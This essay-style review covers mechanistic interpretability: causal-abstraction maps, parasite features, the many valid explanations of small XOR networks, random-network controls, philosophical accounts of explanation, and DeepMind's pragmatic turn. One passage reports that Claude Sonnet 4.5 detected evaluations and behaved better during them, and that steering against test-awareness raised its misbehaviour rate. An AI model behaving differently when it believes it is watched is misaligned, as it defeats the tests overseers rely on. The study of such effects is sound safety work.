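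In the experiments, the maps succeeded even with networks that could not do the task. One task, which Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 Small, was to choose between two names. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the larger ones learn the task. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy was 100% for untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer non-linear map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training.

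Philosophers had met a similar problem long before. Early accounts held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping connects the system's states to the computation's. Critics' "triviality arguments" persuaded many that this standard was too easy to meet. According to Geiger and colleagues, much therefore depends on which mappings one allows.

The theorem proves that the maps exist, but they may be impossible to find in practice. For one algorithm, which copies the first input, accuracy stayed at about 50% even with the non-linear map, probably because the map was not powerful enough. Accuracy was also low when Sutter and colleagues tested maps on names that had not occurred in training, which means those maps had learned facts about particular names rather than a step that the model performs on any name.

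### Restricting the map

One response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. These gave more believable results in the Pythia experiments. They came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and the quality of the match followed the model's real performance much more closely. But there is growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which rotations alone would miss. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, and recommend deciding case by case.

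Geiger and colleagues think that questions about mappings are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. This seems right, and it explains why the transfer tests on Alpaca are better evidence than the 0.90. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests further precautions, such as swapping several variables at once and penalising maps that ignore real causal influences. It acknowledges that a map could still pass if it were made complex enough.

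Even a rotation can produce a false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, and add one unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. This unit has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Suppose its activation is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and another direction controls the verb, with −0.5 for "is" and 0.5 for "are". The base sentence begins "The man next to the counter" and the source sentence begins "The woman next to the counter".

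| | Gender unit | Verb direction | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Source: woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Base with the source's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

After the swap, the model continues with "are". Putting a man's sum into a woman's sentence likewise gives "is". On singular sentences, every swap between a man and a woman therefore matches an algorithm in which gender determines whether the verb is plural, although the model contains no such step. The paper calls this a parasite feature because it relies on a direction that does control the verb.

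An investigator could reject this algorithm without any swaps, since the unaltered model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". A parasite feature is harder to detect when the algorithm also predicts the model's ordinary answers. The researchers found such features in two tasks, agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

Makelov and colleagues' tiny network failed in a similar way, but in that case the patch switched on a unit that is always 0 in ordinary runs. A parasite feature uses a direction that is normally active, so looking for dormant paths would not reveal it. High interchange accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful match, even with simple maps.

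### Counting the matches in a small network

If a network is small enough, researchers can test every candidate explanation of it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on logical functions such as exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units each. They held each trained network fixed and varied only the explanation.

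They searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible subset of the network with everything else removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

In the algorithm-first search, they started with an algorithm and used swaps to look for its variables in the network. For instance, one algorithm computes XOR as "a or b, but not both", and another as "a without b, or b without a". They tested two of the 56 algorithms they had listed, and both matched the network with perfect interchange accuracy, in a total of 159 places.

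As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the algorithm-first search, and none did in the circuit-first search.

These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement. If a unit's activation is the number of inputs that are 1, an investigator who draws a line between 0 and 1 will read it as "or", and one who draws the line between 1 and 2 will read it as "and". These count as different explanations, though both are true of the unit. The circuit-first search can also count a part that is able to compute XOR by itself but that the whole network doesn't rely on. Consistent with this, the number of explanations fell when the researchers trained a network on several functions at once, at least up to four.

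Neither point accounts for the algorithm-first result, because there the whole network was running and the swaps worked every time. The problem also occurs in a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, where Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Nobody can run such a search on a language model, so we don't know how many explanations would pass there. In the small networks, simplicity could not single out one explanation.

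### Random networks as a control

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers later proposed a way to weed out the worst explanations. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

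Their test applies the same method of explanation to the trained network and to copies with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

An explanation passes the test if random networks rarely do as well. The researchers tried this on BERT with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to extract information from a network's activations. The first probes classified film reviews as positive or negative. They did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 20 randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed the test only in BERT's middle layers.

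BERT may have learned something about sentiment despite the result for film reviews. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all of them to meet the usual threshold of 0.05. The later layers did show a clear upward trend relative to the random copies. Probes involve no intervention, so these results are not evidence about interchange accuracy.

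The same control would work for swaps, and Wu and colleagues had already used a simple version of it on Alpaca. It would expose the non-linear maps that matched untrained Pythia models perfectly. It would probably not expose a parasite feature, because a network with random weights has not learned to control verbs and so would have no direction for the feature to use. Méloux and colleagues themselves call correcting such errors "a very low bar". Passing the control shows that an explanation depends on something the network learned, but many incompatible explanations could pass.

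### Treating equivalent interpretations as one

Another response is to count equivalent explanations as one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The two XOR algorithms can therefore match the same network and still be different interpretations.

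Nobody can list every network that implements an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva use an approximation. They take two networks and make variants of each by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave its way of solving the task unchanged. They then check whether each network's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network. The variant should be the closer match about half of the time if the two networks share an interpretation, and nearly always if they don't. The score, called congruity, is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

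To check the congruity score against known answers, they wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

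They then compared language models on a task that involves choosing between two names. Earlier researchers had found one circuit for this in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. If this holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn to one many times larger.

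Unlike the other methods, this one doesn't require researchers to guess the algorithm first, but a high score doesn't reveal what the shared algorithm is. If researchers have missed part of the circuit used to make the variants, a variant may solve the task differently from the original.

### Which differences matter

Some of this variety is harmless. Swapping the labels 0 and 1, or rotating the coordinates within a variable's own group, changes no prediction, and Méloux and colleagues accept uniqueness "up to permissible symmetries". Explanations can also differ only in detail. "Alpaca checks the lower limit" and "Alpaca checks both limits" are compatible because the second includes the first. A variable can also appear in two places because the network copies it. Alpaca completed its checks by about layer 10 at one token, then later copied the results to the last token before answering.

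Two matches conflict if they predict different answers to the same intervention. With only the source input 4, 5, 6, an investigator could not tell whether a network carries x + y or x + z, but trying 4, 5, 9 would distinguish them. More pairs of the same kind help less when the map itself performs the computation attributed to the network, because a flexible enough map can fit those pairs too. To detect this, the investigator needs to test unfamiliar inputs, such as new names, and compare the results with those from random networks.

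The two algorithms for XOR are a harder case because both passed every swap. If their variables are in different units, the network may be running both, and its answer may be overdetermined. An investigator who reports only one has then named a real cause but omitted another. This may hardly matter to someone who wants to know how the network could reach its answer, but it matters a great deal to an engineer who disables the reported steps and expects the behaviour to stop.

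## Whether explanations of models are causal at all

Calling either XOR algorithm a cause of the network's answer assumes that a network is the kind of thing that has causes. Some philosophers think it plainly is, and that ordinary accounts of scientific explanation apply to it unchanged. Others regard a trained model as a piece of mathematics, in which nothing causes anything. Still others would give up on explanations and ask what people can do with a model. Some researchers think large networks are too complex for anyone to find mechanisms in them, whatever the answer to the philosophical question.

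### Four accounts applied to a mammogram

In 2021 the philosophers Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued that people can explain a neural network's output just as they explain any natural phenomenon. Their example was a network that classifies mammograms, and they applied four existing accounts of explanation to it:

- On Carl Hempel's deductive account, an explanation deduces the outcome from laws and particular facts. The network's weights and connections stand in for the laws, the numbers in the image are the facts, and the classification follows.
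- On Hempel's statistical account, details of the training make it probable that the network's outputs are accurate.
- On Wesley Salmon's causal account, the signals that pass between units are causal processes, which interact to produce the output.
- On the account of Machamer, Darden and Craver, the network's parts and their activities form a mechanism.

They also defended the general principle that an explanation is still an explanation when it becomes more complicated. If someone replaces a law with ten more detailed laws that together imply it, the outcome still follows. Model A's rule, combined with an income of 30 and savings of 20, implies a refusal, and a network with a million weights allows the same kind of deduction with far more premises. This seems right, but it makes explanations too easy to produce, since even a complete record of the arithmetic then counts as one.

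Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, rejects all four applications. He objects to the deductive one partly because many settings of the weights would do equally well, so nobody can verify which weights produced an output. This confuses whether the data favour one model over another with whether anyone can check which model was used. The loan records support models A and B equally, but the lender can open its own file and see that the program multiplies income by 2. Only outsiders who cannot see the file are unable to verify the weights.

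Páez also points out that Hempel required laws to be general, whereas a list of weights describes one particular artefact. This is a better objection, but it counts against fitting networks into Hempel's account rather than against explaining them. A watchmaker can explain why one watch runs slow without a law about that watch. As for the statistical account, Páez notes that Erasmus and his co-authors changed the question from why the network gave this result for this patient to why it is usually right.

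Páez argues against both causal accounts that talk of signals is only an analogy, because what passes between units is numbers. He grants that the hardware contains real causes but sees no way to match them with the network's mathematical operations, partly because each run uses different physical elements. But programmers routinely match them. To patch an activation, software must locate it in memory during that run and overwrite it with another number. This changes the output, so the causal description is hard to dismiss as only an analogy.

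### Studying a network like an organism

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) starts from how scientists work rather than from a definition of explanation. It recommends treating complex networks like organisms. Researchers break a behaviour down into smaller tasks (decomposition), find the part that performs each one (localisation), and sometimes build a working system from the resulting description (recomposition). *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) recommends the same strategy.

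Both use the example of curve detectors in Inception v1, the old image classifier with a neuron for cats and cars. Researchers generated the images that most excited each neuron and sorted the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families. They then traced the connections back from the neurons that responded to curves and found that early neurons detected fine stripes, later ones combined the stripes into lines, and still later ones combined the lines into curves. To check whether the last neurons recognised only a few particular curved objects, the researchers also tried artificial curves with different colours and fills, and the neurons responded to those too. Finally, they set the weights of an empty network by hand to match their description, and it responded to pictures much as the trained network did.

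The hand-built copy shows that the described design is enough to detect curves. The copy alone would not show that the trained network uses this design, since different algorithms can give the same answers, but the traced connections are evidence that it does. The explanation's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. Kästner and Crook want explanations of how a whole system works, because only those would let people anticipate its behaviour in new situations, whereas the curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters and does one job in the early layers of a small network.

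Rabiza considers whether such a circuit is a mechanism. Strict mechanists want the physical details, which a description of a network leaves out because the same network can run on different chips. Rabiza answers that the description is a "mechanism sketch", which omits physical structure on purpose. This is convincing for a network that somebody runs, just as an account of the heart can leave out its atoms. He also argues that parts can count as a mechanism through their role in a computation, as with the tape and reading head of a Turing machine, an imaginary computer from mathematics. This argument helps less, because a description of a Turing machine that nobody has built only describes what a mechanism would do if it existed.

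### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability by the explanations it seeks. These must be about the model itself rather than the larger system around it, refer to real things rather than convenient fictions, trace every step from cause to effect, and be falsifiable.

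Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that trained networks already contain explanations, which researchers can extract. They call the ideal account of how a network's learned structures produce its behaviour the "ur-explanation". They count a researcher's explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own at each layer. For example, if a network sums x, y and z by adding x and z first, an explanation that says it adds x and y first is unfaithful, even though it predicts every sum correctly.

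The word "contain" is misleading, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a scientific explanation as an answer to a why-question, and a network's weights are not such an answer. But their argument requires only the weaker claim that there is a fact about which steps the network takes, which is enough to make an explanation of the network true or false.

They also adopt three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents something. The pattern must carry information about it, the model must use that information, and a researcher must be able to make the pattern misrepresent it. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features meets the last condition, since the model then answered as though Dallas were in California.

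Restricting explanations to the model leaves out much of what people now ask about. A language model may be one part of an agent that searches the web, runs programs and calls other models. If such an agent deletes the wrong file, the reason may be something a tool returned, which studying the weights would not reveal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this limit.

Their definition also contains a tension. They describe networks as abstract mathematical objects, but they say that the explanations they want consist of real, physical entities. If a network is abstract, it is not clear how its parts could be physical causes.

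### Models as mathematics

In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman argues that models are abstract and therefore have no causes. His first argument is that training fits a mathematical function to data, and people who ask for explanations want to know how this function behaves, not how a chip computes it. His second is that a model is software, and software is abstract. The same program can run on many machines, so it is not identical to what happens in any of them. The program also sets a standard that a machine can fail to meet, as when the hardware malfunctions.

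He thinks counterfactual explanations can still have value, because a model's outputs depend on its inputs and this dependence can play the role that causation plays in Woodward's account. He finds that a change to a model's input can meet all four of Woodward's conditions on an intervention once the word "cause" is deleted from them.

What-if questions are awkward in pure mathematics because 2 + 2 could not have been 5, and Baron and colleagues use impossible worlds to make sense of them. Questions about a model's inputs are easier, because they only require looking up another value of the same function. Model A's formula, for example, already gives an output for an income of 40. Questions about a model's internals are harder if the model simply is its function. Nobody could then change the 2 in model A's formula, because a different coefficient would make it a different function. Yet an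 engineer who overwrites a weight seems to change something that existed before and still exists afterwards.

Direction is a harder problem. The equation

score = 2 × income + savings

can equally be written as income = (score − savings)/2. From a score of 80 and savings of 20 we can work out an income of 30, but nobody thinks the applicant earns 30 because she scored 80. Some philosophers have suggested that the dependence runs only one way because a given output fits many inputs. Buijsman replies that methods like Wachter's remove this difference, because they return a single closest input. "If the model had approved her, her income would have been 40" then seems as true as the reverse.

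His own solution is that a program computes values in order, each from earlier ones, so overwriting the score during a run can change the decision but not the income. He adds that one can rely on the direction of causation in the computers that run the program. This is sensible, but it brings back the causation he wanted to do without. He could reply that the program has a direction even before anyone runs it, because its instructions specify which value to compute from which. But then the model cannot be just a function, because a function has no steps.

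Buijsman is more convincing about explanations that no run of a model could provide. Suppose 70% of loan applicants in one group would repay and 50% in another. In both groups, a model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. It therefore approves 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62% of the first group and 50% of the second. Any model that approves repayers at the same rate in both groups, and defaulters at the same rate in both groups, will have unequal overall approval rates unless it approves repayers and defaulters equally often, which would make it useless. This arithmetic, rather than any part of the network, explains why a lender cannot meet all three standards of fairness.

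### The function, the program and the run

Buijsman presents his two arguments as complementary, but they are about different things. The network that adds x + y first computes the same function as the one that adds x + z first. If explanations were only about functions, a mechanistic explanation could not be right or wrong about which sum comes first. The two networks differ as programs, and a program also differs from a single run of it on one computer.

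| What "the model" means | A question about it | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The function | Would model A approve an income of 40 with savings of 20? | The formula |
| The program | Does the network add x and y before it adds z? | Interventions on the intermediate steps |
| One run | Why did the lender's computer refuse this applicant? | What that computer did with her data |

In practice, little changes if Buijsman is right about the function and the program. Researchers could keep every experiment and replace "causes" with "determines" in their papers. Buijsman accepts that the easiest way to learn what a model would do is to run it, and that the result will be correct barring bugs or malfunctions.

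The difference between a model's function and a particular run of it matters when something goes wrong. Suppose another applicant earns 50 and has savings of 20, so model A should approve her, but a memory fault changes the 50 to 30 and the computer refuses. It is still true of the function that an income of 30 leads to refusal, but she needs to hear about the fault. European law gives her a right to learn the procedure "actually applied" to her data, which is a fact about the run. The same issue arises when a model generates text by random sampling, because the reply depends on the draw as well as the function.

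Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, similarly distinguishes what someone wants explained from what the explanation draws on. A model's inner workings may be part of the best explanation of a decision even if the applicant does not want the workings themselves explained. Räz also denies that every explanation needs a contrast. Stating the whole of a formula as short as model A's answers "Why was I refused?" whatever alternative the applicant has in mind. Nobody can do that for a large network, so a contrast is needed to narrow the question.

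### Understanding as success in use

After rejecting the four accounts, Páez proposes that the field stop using the word "explanation" and aim for understanding, which he treats as an ability. People understand a model if they can use their knowledge of it, for instance to predict its decisions, repair it or game it. How much they need to know depends on what they are doing. The description they rely on only has to be "true enough".

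He prefers to use surrogates, simple models that imitate complicated ones. He quotes Rudin's argument that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the original model and would make it unnecessary.

Suppose a lender uses model A but describes its decisions with model B, which uses only income. The two models agree about every past customer, so anyone who learned model B would predict those decisions perfectly and pass Páez's test. But they would tell the refused applicant that saving another 20 could not help her, when it would get her the loan. This mistake shows up only if the test includes people whose savings do not follow their income. The more what-if questions the test includes, the harder it is to pass without correctly identifying what causes the model's decisions. Páez is therefore closer to the defenders of causal explanation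 than he sounds.

The evidence for surrogates is modest. Páez cites an experiment in which rules helped people identify the factor behind a system's advice but did not help them predict its advice in new situations. Counterfactuals alone helped with neither, although Warren and colleagues found a small gain in prediction over bare descriptions. One of Páez's examples, a short list of rules for judging the risk of a stroke, is not really a surrogate, because its developers fitted it to patient data rather than to another model's outputs. It predicted about as well as some complicated models, which supports Rudin's advice to use a simple model in the first place.

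### The pragmatic turn

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved in a similar direction for practical reasons. In late 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe. Nanda had already told Rob Wiblin in an interview that July that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely.

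Part of the reason was the team's work on sparse autoencoders. As Nanda recounts in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team spent the first half of 2024 improving how well autoencoders reconstruct activations, but learned little about whether they were useful. It learned much more once it applied them to specific tasks. Autoencoders were good for finding hypotheses nobody had thought of. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods worked better.

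The team's example of useful work came from Anthropic. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour on existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become much better at detecting tests. The researchers compared its activations on prompts about being in a test with those on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activations while it ran. The misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. Nanda concludes that a very crude method was enough here and that near-complete understanding contributed nothing.

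The team has given up on a complete explanation, but its crude method is still an intervention. People conclude from it that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, which is a causal claim. To support that claim, they also need evidence that subtracting an unrelated pattern of the same size would not have had the same effect.

To avoid fooling themselves, Nanda's team now measure progress on proxy tasks, which they can study today and believe track what they ultimately care about. They still allow open-ended exploration, but aim to check after two weeks whether it has led anywhere. At the time of the talk, they were reading transcripts of Gemini 3's reinforcement learning to look for odd behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that much of this is not mechanistic interpretability, and does not ask others to abandon the older goal. Orgad, Barez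 and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want to judge the whole field by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside interpretability research.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, gives the best reason not to judge explanations by their usefulness alone. People who repair software by changing settings until it works cannot predict when it will break again. Similarly, someone who steers a model successfully without knowing why the method works cannot tell whether it will work on the next model. Gao would rather measure how well an explanation matches the network, for example by removing everything outside a proposed circuit.

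By his own account, every current method scores zero on the strictest such measures. He sees progress in circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons, for behaviours roughly as complex as the indirect-object task. The circuit for that task in GPT-2 had two dozen heads with 64 channels each. However, his team found the smaller circuits in new models that it had trained to have few connections. The comparison is good evidence that developers can build networks with simpler mechanisms, but much weaker evidence that GPT-2 contains a simpler mechanism that no one has found yet.

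### Too complex for mechanisms

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the search for mechanisms was a mistake from the start, because networks are complex systems with huge numbers of parts and countless weak, non-linear connections. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp takes up about a kilobyte, a billion times less. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if such a short explanation captured what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model.

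This is a strong argument against a short explanation of everything a model can do, but not against a short explanation of one output. The comparison with weather does not count against causal explanation either, because meteorologists explain storms by pressure and temperature, which are causes at a larger scale than molecules.

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them. This is also a form of intervention, and Kästner and Crook count it as mechanistic interpretability. Much of this dispute is about which variables to use, and some of it is only about what to call "mechanistic interpretability".

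Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, and infer that individual components reveal little. This inference is doubtful because the remaining layers may be compensating for the loss, an effect called self-repair.

Their point about exceptions is harder to answer. Any short description leaves out rare cases, which is where dangerous failures tend to occur. Kästner and Crook give an example that supports the opposing view. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, would classify an apple as a phone if it had a label saying "phone" on it, and ordinary reliability tests had given no warning. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict. This is encouraging evidence that researchers can explain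 a strange failure once someone has seen it, but weaker evidence that they can find such failures first.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also call the track record roughly non-existent. One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Researchers spent months finding components involved in one task, and these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Another example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered. Some of these maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. That is a serious fault, but saliency maps describe inputs, so they are a poor test of whether networks have mechanisms.

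In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts replies that the field has already produced improvements, such as a record-setting image classifier in 2013 and better designs for language and vision models. These are real uses, but Hendrycks and Hiscott are concerned with a different one, knowing that a model is safe.

Kästner and Crook had answered the general worry about size a year earlier. They argued that researchers need not inspect every parameter, because the same patterns recur throughout a network and some of the search can be automated. How well this works is an empirical question, and the results from language models are mixed. Lindsey and colleagues found their attribution graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is evidence against the view that networks have no mechanisms anyone can find, but it is not enough to support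 a claim to understand the model.

### One true account or several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has only one ur-explanation. But they also say that the best explanation depends on who is asking and why, and they quote a maxim that a network can be interpreted only at a given scale of precision. These claims are compatible if the ur-explanation determines what is true and the person asking decides how much of it to report. For example, "income was too low" and "the score was below 100" are both true of model A's refusal.

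Researchers found many accounts of the small XOR networks that passed their tests, which is a bigger problem for the idea of a single underlying explanation. Still, one set of facts about a network's steps could make several of those accounts true, without making any of them best for every purpose.

People might not be able to follow the true account even if they had it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for ideas that a model relies on but no human could grasp. They conjecture that hardly any of these matter to how models behave. They think the field depends on this conjecture being true, but they offer no argument for it. Kästner and Crook are hopeful because scientists have often invented new concepts for unfamiliar things.

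Even an alien concept could be a cause. An investigator might overwrite a pattern of activations and see the model's refusal of an application turn into an approval every time, without knowing what the pattern stands for. She would have found something that made a difference to the decision, but could explain very little to the applicant.
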